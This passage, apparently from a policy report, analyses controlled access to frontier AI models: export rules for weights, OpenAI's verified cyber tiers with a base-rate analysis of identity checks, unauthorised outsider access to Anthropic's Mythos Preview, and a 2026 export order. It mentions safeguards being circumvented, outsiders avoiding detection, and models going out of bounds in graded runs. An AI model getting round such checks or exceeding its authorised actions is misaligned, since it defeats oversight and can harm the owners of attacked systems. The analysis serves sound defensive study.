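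The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury observed that this left companies to weigh the risks and decide for themselves whether to comply. A cautious seller might have followed the rule in case the government changed its mind, and lost customers to a competitor that ignored it. The government never enforced the licence requirement, so nobody can tell from this period whether it would have kept weights out of the wrong hands.

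A new rule, aimed mainly at chips and remote computing, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule removed 4E091 and the authority over weights made abroad. It also removed the exception for friendly countries, along with its security conditions.

A seller of closed weights still can't supply a buyer under sanctions. Unpublished weights also appear to remain subject to the general export regulations, which may require a licence because of who the end user is or what it will do with the product, such as work on weapons. These controls depend heavily on what the seller knows, and a seller that can't see inside an air-gapped server room is unlikely to notice if the use changes. The government can also restrict access to particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered that foreign nationals be excluded from Fable 5 and another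 Claude model.

Under the January 2025 rule, a US developer seeking to install its best closed model on the servers of an ordinary commercial customer in Brazil would have faced a presumption of denial. It can now install the model, provided that no sanction, end-use control or special order applies. The developer decides for itself whether to encrypt the weights, how often the machine needs new authorization to keep running, and what the customer's guards and technicians must promise.

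## OpenAI's verified access tiers, 2025 to 2026

A company that installs closed weights on a customer's server must decide before delivery how far to trust that customer. With API access, it can extend trust in stages, as OpenAI has done since April 2025, when it introduced an identity check for developers. By November 2026, OpenAI ran several levels of access for people who defend computer systems. The highest level gave access to a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them.

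### The identity check of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI published a support page saying that developers would need "Verified Organization" status to use some of its upcoming models, according to *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025). Someone at the organisation had to submit a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, was that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. IT Brew also mentioned a Bloomberg report that people believed to be linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The limit on each document would at least make it harder for one person to open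 hundreds of accounts.

OpenAI has since expanded the check. As of October 2026, its *API Organization Verification* describes a business check and an identity check, and some products require both. For the business check, a company gives its legal name and address. OpenAI may also ask for a registration or tax number and evidence that the applicant may act for the company, and may compare the details it receives with official registers. For the identity check, a person photographs a physical identity document and may have to take a selfie, which OpenAI compares with the portrait on the document. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation, apparently permanently. OpenAI does not list a company's owners among the details it asks for, although its "compliance or risk screening" may cover them.

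Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the 2025 check was a "baby step". She pointed out that criminals can take over a machine that is already logged in, so a provider also has to watch for abnormal behaviour. OpenAI's later programmes partly addressed this concern with rules on account security and more monitoring.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

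On 5 February 2026, OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request and the correct answer are the same whether the user wants to repair the code or to break into software that belongs to somebody else.

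A provider that sees only the text of a request must either refuse it, which turns away many honest programmers, or answer it, which occasionally helps an attacker. OpenAI therefore considered who was asking and for what purpose. Individuals could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed, according to Willison's *14th April 2026* (2026). Researchers who needed still more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only tier.

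OpenAI used automated classifiers to look for signs of suspicious activity by unverified users. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, if a classifier flagged an account, OpenAI sent its requests to a different model, and the user could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access. A programmer who didn't consider himself a security researcher might therefore have to show his passport to keep using the model.

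OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published in May 2026, shows how much the response to a request depends on the customer's level of access. In its example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. At the default level, GPT-5.5 declines and offers to help detect vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less, runs the exploit and reports that it has broken into the test service.

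The printed request in that last exchange doesn't show that the web address belongs to the user. The permissive model appears to assume it does because the account was approved. OpenAI pairs the model with stronger verification, monitoring and limits on approved use, but an identity check can't establish who owns a particular server. A careful provider would also want evidence about the target, such as a signed contract for the test or a code that the owner places on the server.

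### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI expanded the programme on 14 April 2026 and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can analyse software for malware and weaknesses without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that the company should not decide arbitrarily who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI preferred "clear, objective criteria", such as strong identity checks, and wanted to automate them over time. A week earlier, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

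In practice OpenAI also started small, with a first group of a few hundred users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*. OpenAI's principle seems fair, but objective criteria mostly establish that an applicant is a real person or a registered company. Deciding whether the applicant is a defender takes much more judgement.

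On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. System-level filters outside the model can block a request, and if it gets through, the model's training may still lead it to refuse. Blue removes the filters, while Red adds models with different training, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each combination completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

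| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

These results come from OpenAI's own test, which consists of the hardest cases, so we can infer little from them about the everyday defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue. But the danger on this kind of request is concentrated in Red, since an attacker would have gained almost nothing by getting into Blue and nearly everything by getting into Red.

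OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-5.6-Cyber's cyber abilities "High", one level below "Critical". The Next Web pointed out that the framework covers what a model can do but not who may use it. Deciding who may use a model became more pressing on 5 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers.

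### The tiers in late November 2026

The 30 November 2026 version of OpenAI's Daybreak help page lists the models available in each tier. The account rules for individuals come from the 21 November version.

| Access | Who may apply | What OpenAI checks | What it opens | Monitoring and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Identity or business details, if the product requires them | General models with normal refusals | Automated screening |
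| Blue, for individuals | Adults with an eligible paid plan | Government ID, a hardware security key, intended use and other signs of trust | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Misuse monitoring; work only on systems the user owns or may test |
| Blue, for organisations | Companies, through an administrator, and governments | The organisation, its security work and its planned use | The same models, plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra if the organisation also has Red | As above; an administrator chooses the users and projects |
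| Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Separate approval with stronger verification | Fewer refusals on all these models and on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol; GPT-5.6 Cyber | As above, with further access controls |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that OpenAI approves for this model | The customer's security setup as well | GPT-6 Cyber | Added cyber monitoring; API requests from approved networks |

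After a company is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and the user then has to switch it on for a request. These steps are inconvenient, but they mean that an employee who wants help with a spreadsheet normally gets the cautious version. Someone who steals a key from a project where Daybreak isn't enabled also gets only standard access.

OpenAI's most specific rules apply to individuals, who must give up password sign-in and register a physical security key, a small device that proves its owner is present at sign-in. OpenAI first announced the key requirement for September, and existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Under the May 2026 rules, an organisation could instead attest that its sign-in system resists phishing. OpenAI therefore relied on the customer's word about its staff, as a bank often relies on a customer's word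 about its owners.

The rules still change quickly. On 21 November only Red customers could get reduced refusals on Astra. By 30 November Blue users could get them too if their organisation had Red approval. In August OpenAI had described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red.

A Daybreak customer may not resell its access or build it into a product for outsiders, unless it is an approved partner. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike may use the models in security products and client work. A large security firm is probably better at knowing its clients than a maker of booking systems, but OpenAI still has to rely on the firm for this, much as the laboratory in the dental software example relied on its cloud company.

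Verifying the customer also doesn't guarantee that the model will do only what the customer asked. International Business Times Australia reports that, without its deployment safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51 percent of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 percent. Even at the lower rate, a customer running 10,000 similar tasks would see about seven go out of bounds. OpenAI has added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. These could catch a dishonest user as well as a model that goes too far, but only if OpenAI's record of that authorisation is accurate.

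### Requests that OpenAI cannot read

Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither their requests nor its answers after processing them. A hospital or a bank may need this to keep promises to its own patients or clients. OpenAI's developer documentation says the arrangement keeps customers' content out of the logs the company uses to look for abuse.

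OpenAI warned in April 2026 that it might limit access to permissive models for customers whose requests it does not store. An ordinary model's filters can block a bad request immediately, even if nobody keeps logs. A permissive model deliberately allows many of those requests, so the provider depends much more on detecting misuse later. Without logs, it has to rely almost entirely on the identity check. OpenAI had the same concern about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may know less about the user and the purpose.

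Suppose a user asks on Monday how one brand of hospital login page handles passwords. On Tuesday he pastes in some code and asks for flaws, on Wednesday he asks for a demonstration of one of them, and on Thursday he asks how to make the traffic look ordinary. A security tester might reasonably send any one of these requests, but together they look much worse, especially if he ignored an offer on Tuesday to fix the flaw. A system that checks each request separately would miss the pattern.

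OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) describes Private Safety Processing, an attempt to monitor use while keeping the promise of zero data retention. The customer stores the requests and answers on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. An automated system looks for patterns across them. If it finds one, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and its severity but can't read the content. The customer gets the full alert and may share the content if it wants to appeal.

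This seems a good compromise when an honest customer has a dishonest employee, because the employer can read the alert and investigate. It works less well when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's staff might see only that an account showed signs of high-severity intrusion, which a legitimate Red customer could trigger daily. They would have to suspend the account on little evidence or ask a possible attacker for an explanation. The system also has to prevent customers from deleting or altering stored data before the automated review, and OpenAI's August preview did not explain how it would do this.

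Anthropic chose a simpler rule for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business customers must accept 30 days of data retention to use them, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This preserves more evidence for an investigation but excludes customers who can't let anyone else hold their data.

By November, a project with zero data retention needed Private Safety Processing before it could use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI had also put GPT-5.6 Cyber on Amazon's cloud platform, so it was evidently now willing to offer at least some permissive models through other companies' platforms. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's help page mentions only the company's own API and its coding tool, Codex.

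### What a good check does to 100,000 applicants

Even with a fairly accurate check, most of the people refused will be honest, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones. In an invented example, 100,000 people apply for a tier and 20 are malicious. A check that stops 80 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 3 percent of the others would refuse 16 malicious people and about 3,000 honest ones.

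Attackers stopped: 20 × 0.80 = 16

Attackers admitted: 20 − 16 = 4

Honest applicants refused: 99,980 × 0.03 ≈ 2,999

The provider refuses 3,015 people, of whom 16, or about one in 190, are attackers. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence that somebody is dangerous, and a provider that treated refused applicants as suspects would be wrong more than 99 percent of the time. Admission is better evidence of honesty, since only about one admitted applicant in 24,000 is malicious, but only one in 5,000 applicants was malicious before any checks.

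Changing the check moves the harm around:

| Policy | Attackers admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 0 |
| The check above | 4 | 2,999 |
| A stricter check that stops 95% and wrongly refuses 10% | 1 | 9,998 |
| The original check, with one retry | About 7 | About 90 |

The stricter check keeps out three more attackers, but also about 7,000 more honest people. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the tier gives access to. It would not be worthwhile for Blue, which barely changed the model's answers to the most dangerous requests in OpenAI's August test. It might be very worthwhile for GPT-6 Cyber if one attacker could use that model to shut down a power grid.

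The row with a retry is calculated as if each attempt were independent, with an honest person having a 97 percent chance of passing every time and an attacker 20 percent. But somebody whose name the software can't read will fail again for the same reason, and an attacker may learn from his first failure. An appeal to a human would help more than repeating the automated test. At 20 minutes each, reviewing all 3,015 refusals would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year's work for one person. This is cheap for a company of OpenAI's size, although the reviewers would need to be good enough not to let in the 16 attackers.

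The four admitted attackers are a reason to limit what each tier opens. If all four apply for a higher tier, together with 1,000 honest users, a second check with the same error rates would admit 0.8 attackers on average and wrongly refuse 30 honest users. A strict check is much less of a burden when few people have to take it. But the second check has to look at something new, such as the applicant's employer or past work, because someone with a convincing false passport would pass the same passport check again.

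Monitoring after admission can use evidence that did not exist when the person applied. If it flags half of the attackers and 0.1 percent of the honest users, the provider has about 99 accounts to investigate. Two of them, or about one in 50, belong to attackers, compared with one in 24,000 among all admitted users. Monitoring has to continue because the other two attackers still have access.

An attacker can also skip the application and take over an honest customer's account. If this happened to one in 10,000 admitted users each year, there would be about ten malicious users from takeovers, more than twice as many as got through the check. OpenAI's hardware key requirement therefore seems at least as important as its passport checks.

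### Figures that OpenAI has and hasn't published

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many applicants it has refused, how many verified users it has removed, or how often verified users have misused its models. Its public figures for the programme describe its size. In April 2026 it was expanding the programme to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. In November it said that "thousands" of security professionals took part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The detailed percentages in its announcements describe how its models behave, so they can't be used to judge how well it screens people.

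Some of the missing figures would be hard for OpenAI to produce, because it can count the users it removes but not the attackers it never noticed. It could still estimate both error rates in the calculation above. To learn how many honest people it turns away, it could thoroughly investigate a few hundred refused applicants chosen at random. To learn how many attackers get through, it could hire testers to apply with false documents and invented companies. OpenAI has already given GPT-5.4-Cyber to government institutes in the United States and Britain to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards, and it could presumably let them test the application process too.

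### Honest applicants who fail the check

Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum give some idea of who is wrongly refused. One user in a *Requesting Staff Assistance* thread had photographed his ID on a screen instead of photographing the card itself. The check rejected him, and he later understood why. Someone with a stolen image of a passport would also have to photograph it on a screen, so his honest mistake looked like fraud. In the title of another *Requesting Staff Assistance* thread, an applicant blamed software that misread the language of a document. OpenAI's support staff told him that he could not retry and that they could not reset the check.

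The customer in *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* had an account older than ChatGPT. He had verified his personal account first, and verification then failed for his business. He was advised to try an ID that had not already verified another organisation, or wait 90 days. These individual stories don't show how common failure is, because people whose check went smoothly rarely post about it, but they suggest that many failures had nothing to do with risk.

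Other people object to the check itself. The developer who started *OpenAI Non-Announcement* in April 2025 expected biometric data to end up for sale when a partner company went bankrupt or was hacked. The objection is reasonable because people can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. It is particularly reasonable from a researcher who uses a pseudonym to hide from criminals.

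OpenAI has been fairly firm with both groups. Its verification page says that staff cannot manually override a result or explain a decision further, although some applicants may be offered a retry or an appeal. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company can't make exceptions. Those who fail or decline keep the access they already have. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI conceded that Trusted Access "may not be a good fit for everyone" and planned to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. That would help a programmer whom a classifier had flagged by mistake, but not a researcher who needs the permissive models, because the text of the researcher's requests isn't enough to decide whether to allow them.

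Security researchers also complain about the access they get after passing verification. OpenAI acknowledged in August that some had met "persistent refusals" from GPT-5.5-Cyber. In November, The Vanguard USA relayed a TechCrunch report that researchers thought the limits on Blue left them worse off than attackers, who can download an open model and remove its guardrails. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's own models broke into the site during a test, gives this complaint some support. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models refused when Hugging Face tried to use them in its defence, so it turned to an open Chinese model. A defender in the middle of an attack can't wait for an application to be approved, so approval is most useful to organisations that apply before they need it.

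Someone who maintains an important piece of free software alone may have no company to put forward for Red. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that restricted access gives large vendors a head start, while independent maintainers have their code searched for flaws by others. OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme helps maintainers go from finding flaws to fixing them, without requiring each of them to qualify for the most dangerous model. OpenAI said in June that more than 30 open-source projects had joined, and its *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits. But the scheme covers a small fraction of the software that companies depend on, and credits are of no use to somebody who can't get approval.

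### A similar approach for biology

The same ambiguity arises in biology, where a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might both ask how a virus escapes the immune system. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, says OpenAI reserves its most sensitive abilities in both fields for vetted defenders. It also says OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cyber or biology and a second model to decide whether to block the answer. NeuralTrust doesn't say who qualifies for the biological programme or what it gives them access to, so the programme can't be fully compared with Blue and Red.

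A provider could probably verify biologists more easily in one respect, because dangerous experiments usually require a proper laboratory, and a university can confirm that a researcher works in one and that its safety committee has approved the project. There would also be fewer applicants, so a strict check would refuse fewer honest people. However, admitting one attacker could do much more harm. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days and send the fix to every customer, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best and people have to be persuaded to take it. That seems a good reason to make the most sensitive biological tier smaller than Red, and to let most researchers work with a model that still refuses the worst requests.

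## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: an invitation-only model reached by outsiders

OpenAI let defenders apply for its permissive cyber models. Anthropic gave narrower access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It chose about 50 organisations to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. A handful of outsiders reportedly began using the model on the day it was announced.

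### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

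Before offering such a model widely, Anthropic wanted safeguards that would detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less capable Claude model. Two months later, it still lacked them. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no other developer had them either.

According to *Project Glasswing*, a third party's summary of the report Anthropic published with the model, automated classifiers monitored the partners' requests for misuse but did not block those requests. Anthropic therefore relied on its choice of customers to prevent much of the misuse that filters prevent in an ordinary model.

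### Whom Anthropic invited, and on what terms

The launch partners were eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It published no full list, as Tech Brew noted in *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, reportedly had no access.

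In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which an attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The scale of the potential harm is a good reason to give an organisation a tool for finding flaws, but weak evidence that the organisation keeps track of its own logins. Anthropic required each new member to meet security requirements before getting access. Its April announcement mentioned no such condition, although the company may have set one privately.

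Members could use the model only for defensive security work, such as searching their own code and open-source software for flaws or running test attacks on their own systems. At first they also had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that participants had pushed for confidentiality, partly because they feared publicity would attract attackers.

Under pressure from lawmakers, Anthropic loosened this rule in May and let members share findings as long as they gave developers time to fix the flaws. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the critics, wanted OpenAI to do the same in its own programme. In a letter his office published in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, he argued that trusted organisations must be free to report risks of misuse as well as flaws. This seems right, since a participant may be the first to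 notice an unauthorised person using a model.

Members reached the model through Anthropic's API or one of three cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Anthropic could therefore still end anyone's access.

### What the group claimed and what Anthropic confirmed

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that the group had access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group gained access through a vendor's environment.

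Anthropic confirmed much less than the group claimed:

| Question | The group's account, through Bloomberg | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| When did access begin? | 7 April, the day of the announcement | No date given |
| Who had it? | A handful of people, one of them employed by a contractor | No names or numbers; it was investigating a report about a vendor's environment |
| What did they do with it? | Built simple websites; no security work | No comment on use |
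| Did it go further? | One member claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models | No sign of a breach outside the vendor's environment |
| Has it ended? | Not by 21 April | Yes, by 28 April |

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's state bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), states that Anthropic reported revoking the outsiders' access and having no other concerns about access control. The center took its count of three outsiders from press reports and misdated the model's launch by a week. If its account of the revocation is correct, the group used the model for two to three weeks.

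Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a fuller account of its investigation. The public still doesn't know which vendor was involved, or whether Anthropic's logs support the group's story about the websites. The claim about other unreleased models is also unresolved, because Anthropic's statement that it had found nothing outside the vendor's environment would be true even if that environment contained several models.

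### The approved organisations and the actual users

It is fairly easy to vet an organisation such as Apple or JPMorganChase, but much harder to vet everyone who can log in there. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, said "it was bound to happen" and estimated that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access.

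The formula from the LLaMA case gives some support to Lindner's view. If each of 50 organisations has a 0.1 percent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 percent. If we instead count 5,000 employees, each with the same 0.1 percent chance, the overall chance rises to more than 99 percent. Each employee's chance would have to be about 0.001 percent to bring it back to 5 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a short list of organisations can make the risk look smaller than it is.

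The outsiders may have come through one of Anthropic's vendors rather than an approved organisation. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models, and the environment in question belonged to one of them. If so, even perfect vetting of every Glasswing member would not have kept the model from the forum. A complete list of people with access would have included Anthropic's staff and its vendors' staff, as well as the members' employees and contractors.

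The public first learned of the access from journalists. According to heise online's *Anthropic's dangerous AI Mythos*, Anthropic had reportedly not noticed the group. The access still worked when Bloomberg published its story, which also suggests that Anthropic was unaware of it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group reportedly kept to harmless tasks to avoid attention. A classifier that looks for hacking would not flag a harmless task such as building a website.

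Such a request might still have looked odd coming from a Glasswing member, because the programme covered only security work. Large transfers from abroad would look odd in a bakery's bank account for the same reason. But a vendor that tests models has good reason to make many kinds of requests, including for websites, so the content of the requests would have been a poor clue in the vendor's environment.

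### What other precautions would have changed

IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) attributes the incident to well-known techniques and a persistent weakness in how companies manage vendors and contractors. If so, ordinary precautions might have helped, but we can only estimate how much without a full account of the incident.

If Anthropic had required a separate login for each named person, at its vendors as well as its customers, an insider could still have shared his login with friends. But the logs would have tied their requests to his name, and Anthropic could have begun its investigation with him. Knowing this might have deterred him. If Anthropic had also recorded each person's nationality, the records would have been useful in June, when the US government ordered it to exclude foreign nationals from a later model, Mythos 5.

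Binding access to devices would probably have stopped more of the use. The vendor could have issued laptops that each held a secret key in a chip designed to make copying it difficult, and Anthropic could have refused requests from any other machine. Forum members at home then couldn't have connected, even with a valid password. The insider could still have typed in the members' requests and sent back the answers, but that would have been slow and would have left all the activity on one work computer.

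An audit of the vendor could have found people with access they didn't need. But the outsiders got in on the first day, so to prevent this incident, the audit would have had to happen before 7 April and cover the system involved. An annual audit could easily have missed a new model. A simpler rule would be to give a vendor's staff access only to the models they are testing, and to remove that access when the work ends.

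Alerts about unexpected accounts would have been the best chance of catching the group early. At launch, Anthropic could have compared every account that used the model with its list of approved users and investigated any that didn't match. If the group used an approved account, the system would have had to look for a new device, an unfamiliar location or activity at strange hours. Such alerts are often false, since honest employees travel and replace their laptops. If each of 5,000 users set off one false alert every 100 days, Anthropic would have 50 a day to check. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about eight hours. That seems worthwhile if it reduces two weeks of unauthorised use to a day or two.

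Anthropic has since adopted versions of some of these measures for its customers. In October 2026 it announced that Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access tier of its programme for verified security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) allows an organisation in that tier up to 25 users, all from the team named in its application. If the organisation exceeds that limit, all its users lose the programme's access until the number is back to 25 or fewer. The organisation must control the devices used, run background checks and turn off API keys, which work for anybody who holds them. An outside firm that tests an organisation's systems should apply in its own name.

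These rules considerably narrow the gap between vetting an organisation and vetting its users, but about 200 members with 25 users each could still have 5,000 users in total. For many of these controls, Anthropic also accepts the organisation's own statement that they are in place, so a careless customer could promise background checks and not do them. The programme's rules apply to customers, so they would not have covered a contractor that Anthropic had hired unless Anthropic chose to hold its vendors to the same standard.

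### Whether the limited release failed

Tech Brew argued that a restricted release doesn't work if access isn't secure, and that other groups might have used the model without anyone knowing. This objection is strong. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because it considered it too dangerous in the wrong hands, and within a day it had lost control of who was using it. If the outsiders had meant harm, the vetting of Glasswing members would not have stopped them.

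However, very few people seem to have got in, and they reportedly did no harm. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) concluded that the incident undermined the limited release "without entirely defeating it". Anthropic could cut the group off, whereas Meta could not recall the LLaMA weights once people had copied them. Glasswing was also meant to give defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A few hobbyists building websites for two or three weeks would have barely shortened that head start.

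The strength of this second view depends on whether the forum was the only group to get in. The public knows about the forum because somebody showed the model to a journalist, but a criminal who wanted to sell working exploits would have kept quiet. Lindner told Fortune that if a random online forum had reached Mythos, China had too. He offered no evidence that China had reached the model, though it has more resources than a forum. Anthropic reportedly said it had no other access concerns, which is some evidence against Lindner's claim, but it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had explained how it searched.

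If the group had spent those weeks looking for flaws in web browsers, its members would also have kept their findings after losing access, and could have used each flaw until the browser's developer fixed it.

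## The June 2026 order to exclude foreign nationals from two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell quickly which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everybody. This was a much larger problem than the one Anthropic had faced two months earlier, when outsiders reached the older Claude Mythos Preview and it had to find out who was using one model through one vendor.

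### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

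The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company disabled both models that evening and left its other models running.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as a working cyber weapon, while Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave no reasons in his letter, so outsiders had little to judge by besides Anthropic's account.

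A ban on foreign nationals is an odd remedy for a weak safeguard, because an American criminal could get around it in the same way. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That fear would explain the ban better, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government never raised the issue. The government may simply have used its power over exports because that was the legal power it had available.

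### A licence requirement sent to one company

*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

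A file of weights illustrates these terms. Sending the file from Virginia to Paris is an export. Sending it on from Paris to Delhi is a reexport, and handing it to another company in Paris is an in-country transfer. Showing it to a Brazilian engineer in San Francisco is a deemed export to Brazil, even though the file has not moved. Showing it to her in Paris would be a deemed reexport.

The government usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. But BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A letter applies only to the company that receives it, so Anthropic's competitors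 could go on serving foreign customers.

Anthropic could apply for an "individually-validated" licence through a government website. That might have worked for a few dozen Mythos 5 partners, since officials could consider them one by one, but it was unworkable for a product that anybody with an email address could use.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, including people with no obvious link to those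 agencies.

### Whom the order covered

Anthropic described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, but Lutnick's letter used the narrower term "foreign person". Under the export regulations, that term leaves out US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), and some refugees and people granted asylum.

Permanent residents get this treatment because of the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a release of technology counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The assumption seems to be that people eventually take what they learn home, and a permanent resident's home is the United States. A colleague on a temporary work visa may have done the same job for longer and still count as foreign. The distinction is workable in law but a poor guide to which of them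 is more likely to misuse a model.

The letter also covered any destination abroad, so a user's location mattered separately from his nationality. If using a model counts as receiving an export, the order would have worked roughly like this:

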